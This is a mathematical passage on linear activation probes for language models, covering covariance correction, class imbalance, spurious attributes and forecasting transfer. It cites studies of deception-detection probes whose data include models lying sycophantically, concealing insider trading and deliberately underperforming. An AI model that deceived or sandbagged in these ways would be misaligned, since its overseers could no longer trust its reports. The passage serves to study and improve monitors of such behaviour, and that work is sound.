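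Setting $\gamma = 0$ applies the full correction, and $\gamma = 1$ applies none. In the two-dimensional example, $\gamma = 0.5$ gives an AUROC of 0.86 on the source, between 0.75 for the mean difference and 0.93 for the Fisher direction. After the variances swap, it gives 0.69, which is again between the AUROCs of those two directions.

The penalty in logistic regression has a similar effect. At $w = 0$, the gradient of the logistic loss on balanced classes is proportional to $-\delta$. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, so the fitted direction is close to the mean difference, but with a weak penalty it can be far away. Results for a logistic probe can therefore depend heavily on a penalty that was chosen for other reasons.

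*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) derives the error of $w_\lambda$ when $d$ and $n$ are both large and the test data come from the training distribution. It describes the added term as a heuristic for classification, whereas in regression the term has a Bayesian justification. Its formula shows how $\lambda$ trades estimation error against the benefit of correcting for covariance. Distribution shift is a separate reason to shrink, since even a perfectly estimated source covariance can be wrong for the target. Tuning $\lambda$ on held-out source data accounts only for the estimation error. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between models instead of between datasets. Going from $\gamma = 0.9$ to the plain mean difference lowered AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it after transfer from 0.81 to 0.82.

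## How class proportions and correlated attributes enter the mean difference

Covariance correction takes the mean difference as given, but that vector depends on how the source data was assembled. Class proportions affect only how precisely it can be estimated. An attribute correlated with the label changes the vector itself, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove this effect.

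### Few positives, many negatives

The population mean difference, $\delta = E[x \mid y=1] - E[x \mid y=0]$, is the same whether positives make up half of the data or one example in a thousand, because each average includes only examples from its own class.

Proportions do affect the estimate. If the classes share a covariance $\Sigma$, the average of $n_1$ positives has covariance $\Sigma/n_1$ and the average of $n_0$ negatives has covariance $\Sigma/n_0$. For independent examples these add:

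$$\text{Cov}(\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0) = \Sigma\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right).$$

With 5 examples of each class, the factor in brackets is 0.40. Raising the number of negatives from 5 to 1,750 cuts it to about 0.20, and adding more can't bring it below 0.20 because the five positives alone contribute that much. Ten examples of each class also give 0.20, so adding five examples to each class reduces the factor as much as adding unlimited negatives.

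If the true gap has length 4 and activations have unit variance in 100 dimensions, the earlier approximation for estimation error gives an AUROC of about 0.93 with 5 negatives and 0.97 with 1,750. Discarding negatives to balance the classes would lose this gain. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, likewise found that with one to ten positives, using many negatives beat balanced training on average.

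If the classes have the same covariance and the total number of examples is fixed, balancing the classes reduces the noise in the mean difference. A set of $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives gives the same noise as a balanced set of $4 n_1 n_0/(n_1 + n_0)$ examples, so 1,000 examples with 10% positives give the same noise as 360 balanced ones. If the classes have different covariances, the noise has covariance $\Sigma_1/n_1 + \Sigma_0/n_0$, and extra negatives help even less when the scarce positives also vary more.

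When positives are scarce, the midpoint threshold can also be badly wrong even if the probe ranks examples well. The average of five positives contains sampling noise, and the probe direction contains the same noise, so those five examples score higher on average than new positives do. The excess is about $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n_1$, which is 20 in the 100-dimensional example. Half of it goes into the midpoint, so the threshold is about 10 too high. With exact averages, the average positive would score 8 above the threshold and the average negative 8 below. Instead, the average new positive scores about 2 below the threshold. The probe catches only 37% of positives, with 0.1% false alarms, despite its AUROC of 0.97.

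Setting the threshold at the overall mean, as Marks and Tegmark do, fails in the opposite way here. That mean is almost the same as the negatives' mean, so the probe flags about half of all negatives. Similarly, Mojiri, Khalili and Hamadani (2021) prove in *New Hard-thresholding Rules based on Data Splitting in High-dimensional Imbalanced Classification* that LDA can ignore the scarce class entirely in high dimensions. Setting the threshold on held-out examples avoids these problems because their noise is independent of the noise in the probe.

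### Base rates and the best threshold

Label shift moves the best threshold, and for Gaussian scores a formula gives its new position. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives in the target data, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the densities of positive and negative scores. Flagging a text with score $s$ lowers the expected cost when

$$\pi\, f_1(s)\, c_{\text{miss}} > (1-\pi)\, f_0(s)\, c_{\text{false}},$$

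where $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{false}}$ are the costs of a missed positive and a false alarm. If the scores are Gaussian with means $m_1$ and $m_0$ and a common standard deviation $\sigma$, taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

$$\tau^* = \frac{m_1 + m_0}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m_1 - m_0} \log \frac{(1-\pi)\, c_{\text{false}}}{\pi\, c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

When the classes are balanced and both kinds of error are equally serious, the logarithm is zero and the midpoint is the optimal threshold. The optimal threshold rises when positives are rarer and falls when misses are more serious. This shift is largest for weak probes because the gap between the classes is in the denominator.

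Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that an alarm is genuine are the prior odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, times recall divided by the false-alarm rate. For a probe with an SNR of 3, used where one text in a thousand is positive, three choices of threshold give:

| Threshold optimal for | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes, equal costs | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
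| 1 in 1,000, a miss costs 100 times a false alarm | 77% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000, equal costs | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in every row because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate. So even when a direction transfers perfectly, an operator may have to choose between missing most positives and investigating mostly false alarms.

Changing the class proportions of the training set doesn't help with this. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) points out that a new class prior shifts every example's log-odds by the same constant, so adding minority examples uniformly doesn't change the ideal classifier's AUROC. For a difference-of-means probe, copying every positive example ten times leaves both class means unchanged.

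### When the classes vary by different amounts

The threshold formula assumes equal spreads. Suppose instead that negative scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and positive scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The AUROC is 0.91, but the ratio $f_1/f_0$ peaks at only about 9, at a score of 4. It then falls because the negatives' wider spread produces most of the highest scores. Below a base rate of about 10%, no score makes a text more likely positive than negative, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, it is best to flag nothing. With equal spreads and the same AUROC, the ratio would keep rising with the score, and some threshold would always do better than flagging nothing.

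When the class covariances differ, the Fisher direction also depends on class proportions, even with unlimited data. LDA weights each class's covariance by that class's share of the data, and Ying and colleagues write the pooled covariance as $(1-\pi)\Sigma_0 + \pi\Sigma_1$. But the AUROC depends on the equally weighted average of the two covariances.

For example, let the means differ by 2 on each of two axes. The positives have variances of 4 and 1 on these axes, and the negatives have variances of 1 and 4. LDA trained on balanced classes weights both axes equally and has an AUROC of 0.90. If only 1% of the training data is positive, the pooled covariance is almost entirely that of the negatives, so LDA puts most of its weight on the first axis, where the negatives vary little but the positives vary a lot. Its AUROC falls to 0.86. The mean difference has an AUROC of 0.90 at any class proportion.

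This agrees with earlier results on LDA that *Matrix sketching for supervised classification with imbalanced classes* (2019) summarises. Xue and Hall found that rebalancing improves LDA's AUROC most when it makes the classes equal in size, but that the improvement is small when the classes have similar covariances.

### Attributes that accompany the label

So far, each class has had the same distribution in the source and the target. But a class usually contains several kinds of examples, and their proportions can change. For instance, most of the harmful prompts in a training set might contain code if whoever collected them was interested in cyberattacks.

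Let $a$ be an attribute that a text either has or lacks. Suppose the concept adds a vector $\delta_c$ to the activation and the attribute separately adds $\delta_a$. The average activation of class $y$ is then

$$E[x \mid y] = \mu + y\,\delta_c + P(a \mid y)\,\delta_a ,$$

and subtracting one class from the other gives

$$\delta = \delta_c + \big[P(a \mid 1) - P(a \mid 0)\big]\,\delta_a .$$

The bracket, written $g$ from here on, measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the label. It is 0 when the attribute is equally common in both classes, 1 when every positive has it and no negative does, and negative when it is more common among negatives. $g$ does not depend on how common the attribute is overall.

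In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a similar decomposition that doesn't require the two effects to add. Their attribute term uses the whole gap between examples with and without the attribute, so it also includes some of the concept's own effect. One of their datasets has 19,237 chest X-rays, labelled for a collapsed lung and for a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 39% of the images with a collapsed lung show a tube, against 1% of the rest, so a mean difference for collapsed lungs contains 0.38 times the tube vector. But 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of the rest, so a mean difference for tubes would contain 0.77 times the collapsed-lung vector, about twice the coefficient for the same association.

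The sign of $g$ can reverse between two datasets that seem to cover the same topic. Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and −0.63 for such statements with "not" inserted. If the model also represents how plausible or closely associated the words are, this attribute enters the two mean differences with opposite signs. Training on both datasets together brings $g$ closer to zero, which is why Marks and Tegmark included such pairs.

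### A worked example

Suppose the concept moves activations by 2 along one axis, the attribute moves them by 4 along a second, and there is unit noise on both. In the source data, 90% of positives and 10% of negatives have the attribute, so $g = 0.8$ and the mean difference is

$$\delta_s = (2,\; 0.8 \times 4) = (2,\; 3.2).$$

The probe puts more weight on the attribute than on the concept. The attribute's presence also varies within each class, which adds $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 4^2 = 1.44$ to the variance along the second axis and brings it to 2.44. In the source, the gap between the classes' mean scores is $2^2 + 3.2^2 = 14.24$, and the variance of the scores within each class is $4 \times 1 + 10.24 \times 2.44 = 28.99$. The SNR is therefore 2.65 and the AUROC is about 0.97.

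If the attribute's frequency changes to 50% in both classes, the second axis no longer contributes to the gap, which drops to 4. The within-class variance along that axis rises to 5, and the AUROC falls to 0.65. If the association reverses, so that 10% of positives and 90% of negatives have the attribute, the gap is $4 - 10.24 = -6.24$ and the AUROC is 0.21.

These figures are approximate because each class's scores are a mixture of two Gaussians. As with mixed positives earlier, the remedy is to treat each subgroup separately. He and colleagues do this for pairs of a positive and a negative, which here fall into three kinds:

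| Who has the attribute | Probe's AUROC on such pairs | Share of pairs, source | Share, attribute uninformative | Share, association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the positive | 0.999 | 81% | 25% | 1% |
| Both or neither | 0.77 | 18% | 50% | 18% |
| Only the negative | 0.05 | 1% | 25% | 81% |
| **All pairs** | | **0.95** | **0.65** | **0.19** |

The probe's AUROC on each kind of pair stays the same, and only the mixture of pairs changes. A researcher who knows which source texts have the attribute can therefore measure the AUROC on each kind of pair and forecast the overall AUROC for any new mixture, provided the classes otherwise stay the same. The forecast needs enough exceptions in the source, and here only 1% of source pairs are of the kind that matters most after a reversal.

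The attribute lowers the mean difference's AUROC even on pairs where both examples have it or neither does. The AUROC on these pairs is 0.77, because the mean difference's weight on the second axis adds noise. Using the first axis alone would give 0.92 on every kind of pair.

The correlated attribute also makes the source threshold unreliable. The AUROC is 0.77 whether every target text has the attribute or none does. But with the threshold at the source midpoint, the probe flags 88% of negatives when every text has the attribute, and only 12% of positives when none does.

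How bad can it get? When the concept and attribute vectors are perpendicular, the gap in average scores on the target is

$$\delta_s^\top \delta_t = \lVert\delta_c\rVert^2 + g_s\, g_t\, \lVert\delta_a\rVert^2 .$$

The gap is negative only if $g_s g_t$ is below $-\lVert\delta_c\rVert^2/\lVert\delta_a\rVert^2$. In the example, this happens once $g_t$ falls below −0.31, well before the association fully reverses. An attribute that affects activations less than the concept does can't make the gap negative, because $g_s g_t$ is never below −1.

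### How much the Fisher direction discounts an attribute

The Fisher direction divides the second component by its within-class variance, which gives $(2,\; 3.2/2.44) = (2,\; 1.31)$, so the attribute still gets weight, but less than the concept. Its exact AUROCs are 0.97 in the source, 0.78 when the attribute is uninformative and 0.46 when the attribute's association reverses. The Fisher direction does better than the mean difference in all three cases, but worse than the first axis alone in the last two.

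The discount comes entirely from the exceptions, the positives without the attribute and the negatives with it, because they make the attribute vary within each class. If 99% of positives and 1% of negatives have the attribute, this adds only 0.16 to the variance within each class, and the Fisher weight on the second axis is 3.38, compared with 3.92 for the mean difference.

If the attribute matches the label perfectly, it adds no within-class variance. Both methods then use the direction $(2, 4)$, and the AUROC after a complete reversal is 0.03. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyzes a Gaussian model of this kind, where the optimal direction for the source data is the plain mean difference. Such data don't distinguish the attribute from the concept, so no method can separate them without outside information.

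With a large attribute and some exceptions, the discount can be dramatic. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse a model with a core feature, an attribute that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many noise features. They whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that its covariance is the identity, and then fit the linear classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin. They derive the weights it approaches as the numbers of examples and noise features grow together. The ratio of the attribute's weight to the core feature's is

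$$\frac{w_a}{w_c} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\gamma\,(1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the scale of the attribute feature, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of either feature before scaling, and $\rho$ is the correlation between attribute and label. The Fisher direction has the same ratio. In their simulation, with $\gamma = 5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, it is about 0.004. The mean difference has a ratio of $\rho\gamma = 4$. A larger attribute scale thus lowers the Fisher weight and raises the mean-difference weight. But the ratio is never zero while $\rho$ is positive, so whitening reduces reliance on the attribute without removing it.

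An ordinary logistic probe can also pick up a correlated attribute, as the mean difference does. Holstege and colleagues show that a penalty on large weights falls more heavily on directions where the data vary little. The probe therefore relies more on high-variance directions, and a prominent attribute often lies along one of them. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) simulated Gaussian data and found that whether LDA or logistic regression generalises better depends on the strength of the spurious correlation and the amount of noise.

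If attribute labels are available, a difference-of-means probe can remove the attribute exactly. The researcher computes one mean difference among texts with the attribute and another among texts without it, then averages the two. In the example, both differences are $(2, 0)$, and the AUROC is 0.92 whatever the association between attribute and class. This method adds sampling noise because the exceptions are few, as with scarce positives. With 1,000 texts per class and 10% exceptions, the noise variance in directions unrelated to the attribute rises 2.8-fold. With 1% exceptions, it rises 25-fold, and with no exceptions, the method cannot be used.

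### Labels that leave no mean difference

A concept can also be invisible to the mean difference even when the activations determine it completely. Consider two attributes, $a$ and $b$, that separately add $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, and a label that is positive when exactly one of them is present (an exclusive-or). If both are independent coin flips, the positives are an equal mix of texts with only $a$ and texts with only $b$. The negatives are an equal mix of texts with both and texts with neither. The class averages are

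$$E[x \mid 1] = \mu + \frac{\delta_a + \delta_b}{2}, \qquad E[x \mid 0] = \mu + \frac{0 + (\delta_a + \delta_b)}{2},$$

which are equal. With finite data, a difference-of-means probe would point along whatever sampling noise remained. The classes do differ in covariance: the positives spread out along $\delta_a - \delta_b$ and the negatives along $\delta_a + \delta_b$. A quadratic classifier could use this, but a linear one can't.

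The truth of statements about cities has this structure, because such a statement is true when either the city is in the named country or the sentence contains "not", but not both. Suppose a model added only these two attributes to its activations. If half of the statements were negated, the mean difference between true and false statements would be zero. If only 20% were negated, the city would match the country in 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones, so the mean difference would be $0.6\,\delta_a$. The resulting probe would detect whether the city is in the named country. It would look like a truth probe on similar data, but on a set with 80% negations it would label most true statements false and most false statements true.

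Language models often compute such combinations, and the activations then contain a third vector for the exclusive-or itself. This vector restores a mean difference, but it also creates a new kind of spurious attribute. Suppose someone trains a probe for $a$ on texts that all lack $b$. On those texts, $a$ and the exclusive-or are identical, so the mean difference is $\delta_a + \delta_x$, where $\delta_x$ is the exclusive-or's vector. On texts that all have $b$, they are opposites, so the mean difference is $\delta_a - \delta_x$. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the probe falls to chance on texts with $b$, even though $b$ never varied in the training data.

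*Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests why the damage is usually smaller. In its toy model, a probe needs much larger weights to read out the exclusive-or than to read out a basic feature, so a penalty on large weights favours the basic feature. The mean difference should also favour the basic feature, even without a penalty, because a feature that requires large weights tends to change the activations only slightly. If $\delta_x$ is half as long as $\delta_a$, and the noise is the same in both datasets, the SNR on the new texts is 60% of its original value.

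Whether a mean difference exists can also depend on where in the model a researcher reads the activations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a small transformer in which no linear rule can separate true from false examples before layer normalisation, which divides each activation vector by its length. True and false examples have vectors of different lengths, and normalisation turns this into a difference along one fixed direction, which a linear probe can detect.

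### Equal means and linear predictors

The exclusive-or is one instance of a general theorem. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a model's activations, proves that two conditions are equivalent:

- Every class has the same mean activation.
- For every convex loss function, no linear predictor $w \cdot x + b$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, such as the logistic loss or squared error, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the predictor's average output for that class. If the classes have equal means, a linear predictor has the same average output for all of them, so always predicting that output does at least as well. The other half starts from the best constant prediction under the logistic loss. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights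 is proportional to $-\delta$, so if $\delta$ isn't zero, a small step along $\delta$ lowers the loss.

Training a new logistic probe on the target data can recover the concept if the mean difference has rotated by 90 degrees, but it won't help at a layer where the classes have equal means in that data.

The theorem covers convex losses, which AUROC is not. He and colleagues note that some linear scores can still rank the classes when the class means are equal. Suppose all negatives score 0, while 90% of positives score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, yet the AUROC is 0.9. Neither a difference-of-means probe, which is a zero vector here, nor a fully optimised logistic probe, which outputs a constant, would find this direction. If each class's scores are Gaussian, equal means imply an AUROC of 0.5.

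*LEACE* also turns the theorem into a method for erasing a concept by making the smallest linear change to the activations that equalises the means. In the worked example, using this method to erase the unwanted attribute before building a probe overcorrects. Texts with the attribute are mostly positive, so the gap between texts with and without it, $(1.6, 4)$, includes some of the concept. After that gap is erased, the only remaining score is $x_1 - 0.4\,x_2$, which penalises the attribute. Its AUROC is 0.66 in the source, 0.85 when the attribute is uninformative and 0.97 when the association reverses.

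He and colleagues prove that some distortion of this kind is unavoidable. If the concept and the attribute are associated, a linear score can't at once separate the concept's classes on average, have equal means with and without the attribute, and be free of the attribute within each class. They propose erasing only the attribute differences within each class. In the example, that leaves the first axis and its AUROC of 0.92.

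### A guarantee for editing

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI proved a result about changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The result can sound like a general argument for the mean difference. In this setting, a researcher wants to push the model towards a concept but has imperfect labels, and the model may use a related concept instead, such as what people believe rather than what is true. Belrose assumes that the model computes its concept as a linear function of its activations, $r \cdot x + b$, with unknown weights $r$. Belrose also assumes that this function predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant does, under a convex loss that always falls as the prediction moves towards the correct label.

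By the same Jensen argument, these assumptions imply $r \cdot \delta > 0$, so adding the mean difference to an activation always moves the readout in the intended direction. Any other direction has a component perpendicular to $\delta$, and some readout consistent with the assumptions weights that component so negatively that the edit has the opposite effect. The mean difference is therefore the edit with the best worst case. The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, because a readout scaled down towards zero still satisfies the assumptions, and its response can be arbitrarily small.

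The theorem implies nothing about detection under distribution shift. Editing works if $r \cdot \delta_s$ is positive, and both vectors come from the source setting. With Gaussian scores, better-than-chance detection on new data requires $\delta_s \cdot \delta_t > 0$, but the theorem does not constrain the target mean difference $\delta_t$.

In the worked example, if the model reads the concept from the first axis, adding $(2, 3.2)$ steers it in the intended direction, but a probe along the same vector ranks the reversed data with an AUROC of 0.19. Belrose's post mentions evidence that difference-of-means probes are robust to distribution shift and leaves the explanation to future work.

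## Forecasting transfer from means and covariances, checked against measurements

The binormal formula gives a probe's AUROC on new data once the target means and covariance are known. Two papers from 2026 tested a closely related forecast on language models. They used logistic probes, but most of the algebra applies to any direction.

### Ten datasets of truths and lies

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) investigates why a probe for one kind of falsehood sometimes detects another kind and sometimes doesn't. Five of its ten datasets contain true and false statements of one type each: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In a sycophancy dataset, the model lies by abandoning its own answer to a science question to agree with a supposed expert. In an "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person,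 so true statements count as lies. The remaining three cover role-played lies, concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

The paper averaged activations over the response at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, trained a logistic probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. It tried difference-of-means probes only during tuning, at five layers already picked for logistic probes, so it is weak evidence about which kind of probe transfers better.

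Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five statement types also worked on each other's data, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed that training on one dataset didn't find.

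To explain the pattern, they compared each probe with one trained on the target data. Call the source probe the candidate, $w$, and the probe trained on the target the reference, $r$. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w, r) = \frac{w^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, r}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w}\,\sqrt{r^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, r}},$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance of all target activations, with both classes taken together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The similarity is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target texts.

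A plain cosine compares the probes' weights directly, including weights on directions in which the target activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so two probes can have almost perpendicular weights and still give similar scores. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets. Transfer from definitional to empirical truth had an AUROC of 0.99 and transfer from sycophancy to definitional truth had 0.60, but the plain cosine could not distinguish the two cases.

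A linear fit of cross-dataset AUROC on the Mahalanobis cosine had $R^2 = 0.98$, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. In simulations with five data distributions, some heavy-tailed or skewed, $R^2$ was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain cosine.

### Why the relationship is nearly straight

In June, Ying and colleagues followed this up with 24 datasets: the same ten, six on classifying gender, and eight standard language benchmarks for tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. They split each target dataset in half, used one half to train the reference and compute the covariance, and measured the candidate's AUROC on the other half.

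| Model and datasets | $R^2$, Mahalanobis cosine | $R^2$, plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

At three other layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, $R^2$ was between 0.963 and 0.990. Ignoring the correlations between activation entries and keeping only each entry's own variance reduced $R^2$ on the language benchmarks from 0.936 to 0.002.

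They also derived the relationship. Let $s$ be the candidate's SNR on the target and $z$ the highest SNR any linear probe could reach there, which they call the Fisher distance. For balanced classes, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the classes:

$$\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma_t + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta_t \delta_t^\top .$$

Take the target's Fisher direction as the reference, $r = \Sigma_t^{-1}\delta_t$, and scale the candidate so that $w^\top \Sigma_t w = 1$, which makes $w^\top \delta_t = s$. The three parts of the cosine are then

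$$w^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}} r = s\left(1 + \tfrac{z^2}{4}\right), \qquad w^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}} w = 1 + \tfrac{s^2}{4}, \qquad r^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}} r = z^2\left(1 + \tfrac{z^2}{4}\right),$$

and dividing gives

$$\cos_\Sigma(w, r) = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1 + z^2/4}{1 + s^2/4}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}} \quad \text{as } z \to \infty .$$

Plotted against $s$, this limit is an S-shaped curve. So is the AUROC, $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$. The two curves flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line, with a slope of $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564$ at the centre:

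| SNR of the candidate | Mahalanobis cosine (large $z$) | AUROC | Straight line, $0.5 + 0.564 \cos_\Sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Near a cosine of 1 the line would predict AUROCs above 1, and the true curve bends to stay below it.

### Difference-of-means probes and other exceptions

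Ying and colleagues list four conditions under which the linear relationship breaks down. One is the use of difference-of-means probes, which lowers $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.79 on the truthfulness data. It is slightly unclear whether they replaced the candidate probes or the reference probe. They conclude that the law doesn't predict generalisation for "diffmean-style probes", which sounds like a restriction on candidates. But in both the introduction and the limitations section they attribute the problem to the reference direction, and the derivation supports this. The proof uses the reference $r = \Sigma_t^{-1}\delta_t$ but no property of the candidate $w$ except its SNR, so a difference-of-means candidate should follow the same curve as any other, provided the reference is the Fisher direction.

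If the reference is the target's mean difference instead, the numerator becomes $w^\top \Sigma_t \delta_t + \frac{s}{4}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$. Its first term isn't determined by the SNR, so two candidates with the same SNR can have different cosines. The earlier two-dimensional example, with a mean difference of (2, 2) and variances of 1 and 16, shows how misleading this can be:

| Candidate | AUROC | Cosine with target mean difference | Cosine with target Fisher direction |
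|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet entry only, (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Noisy entry only, (0, 1) | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

Most of the variance in the mean-difference probe's scores comes from the noisy entry, so they correlate most strongly with the scores of the probe that uses only that entry, even though that probe is the worse detector.

The SNR formula can forecast how a difference-of-means probe transfers without using a reference. It works for every direction with roughly Gaussian scores, and for a fixed probe it requires only two means and two variances of the score. Ying and colleagues checked the formula on logistic probes by computing each candidate's SNR on one half of the target data and its AUROC on the other. The points lay close to the predicted curve, which had no fitted parameters, in all eight combinations of model, layer and subject.

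The other three exceptions concern the target data or the choice of covariance:

- With the within-class covariance in place of the total covariance, the cosine is exactly $s/z$. It no longer flattens along with the AUROC, and $R^2$ falls to 0.83.
- When no probe separates the classes well, each task has its own slope. If the highest possible SNR is 1, a cosine of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.76. In simulated tasks with Fisher distances from 0.1 to 2, a single line had an $R^2$ of 0.67.
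- Unbalanced classes replace the factor ¼ with $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of positives. With a large Fisher distance, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 has a cosine of 0.71 on balanced data and 0.20 when 1% of texts are positive. Mixing simulated tasks with between 50% and 0.4% positives gave an $R^2$ of 0.84.

The straight line is therefore poorly suited to monitors for rare events, even though their AUROC and SNR don't depend on the base rate.

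### What the large Fisher distances mean

The common slope requires a large Fisher distance. Ying and colleagues report values from 22 to 2,725, but these are the maximum SNRs, which probably reflect overfitting, as explained earlier. Even the largest training halves have only about 2,000 examples for at least 3,584 dimensions, so the estimated covariance has no inverse for any task.

The value then depends on how the researcher makes the matrix invertible. For their LDA reference, they added $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ to the diagonal. If they did the same for the distances, and the mean difference has length $\ell$ outside the span of the within-class variation, the Fisher distance is at least

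$$\frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = 1{,}000\,\ell .$$

Choosing a $\lambda$ a hundred times larger would shrink this contribution tenfold without any change in the data.

Held-out performance gives a better idea of the scale. An AUROC of 0.95 on a probe's own dataset implies an SNR of 2.3, so the true Fisher distance is at least 2.3. The slope at the centre would be 0.43 for a distance of 2.3 and 0.50 for a distance of 4, instead of 0.56. If the true distances were this low, the slopes would differ visibly between datasets.

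Overfitting probably explains why the measured points nonetheless fall on one line. With more dimensions than examples, a weakly penalised reference can reproduce the labels of its training half almost perfectly. Its correlation with the candidate then almost equals the correlation between the candidate's scores and the labels. For balanced classes, that correlation is $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$, the large-distance limit of the cosine, however far apart the classes really are.

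The high $R^2$ is therefore good evidence for the binormal formula but little evidence about the reference direction. The cosine is also less useful as a forecast, because training the reference requires labelled target data, and anyone who has such data can measure the candidate's AUROC directly. It is more useful for explaining why two probes with nearly perpendicular weights give similar results.

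### A test on mean differences from role-play

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested the cosine on mean differences. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer questions while playing deceptive or honest characters, such as a "spin doctor" or a "fact checker". They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the average of the honest characters from that of the deceptive ones. This gave them a difference-of-means probe trained on no examples from the lie-detection datasets it is applied to.

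A pre-registered test used ten probes, each built from a different family of role-play questions, and measured how well each probe detected lies in five datasets. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 67% of the variation in AUROC, and the plain cosine explained 41%. The 95% interval for the difference was 14 to 37 percentage points.

Weighting by covariance also improves the prediction for mean differences, although the fit is much looser than 0.98. The looser fit may be partly because the probes differed less from one another. Their average AUROCs over the five datasets were all between 0.77 and 0.91, which left less variation for any predictor to explain.

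Al Zami and colleagues also tested ordinary logistic probes, which averaged 0.983 on their own datasets and 0.732 on others. For these probes, the Mahalanobis cosine had an $R^2$ of 0.82, the plain cosine 0.19, and the correlation between a probe's scores and the labels 0.93. They point out that with a near-perfect reference, the cosine reduces to a measure of the candidate's own effect size, which agrees with the overfitting explanation above.

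### Which parts of a direction transfer

A low SNR shows that a probe fails, but not which part of its direction causes the failure. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for that part by splitting activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the source activations vary along them.

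Logistic probes trained on 231 role-play responses from Llama-3.1-8B transferred unevenly to three other deception datasets. The full probe had an AUROC of 0.874 when the model denied earlier insider trading, 0.706 when it had to report on its own trades, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed. Probes trained on the target data, using only the top 100 source components, had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The source components therefore contained the necessary information, but the source probe weighted it badly.

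Next, they used target labels to choose components one at a time, while still fitting the weights on source data. Selecting 8 to 15 components raised the AUROC to 0.929 on trading reports and 0.832 on underperformance. This confirms that some components of the source data carry over and others don't, but it isn't a practical fix, since anyone with those labels could train a target probe instead.

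Simple rules did not find these components. Choosing those with the largest weights in the source probe gave about the same transfer as the full probe. Choosing those with the largest weights in a target probe worked on trading reports but fell below chance on underperformance. The SNR formula suggests a reason. Along the components, the gap in target scores is

$$w^\top \delta_t = \sum_k w_k\, \delta_{t,k} .$$

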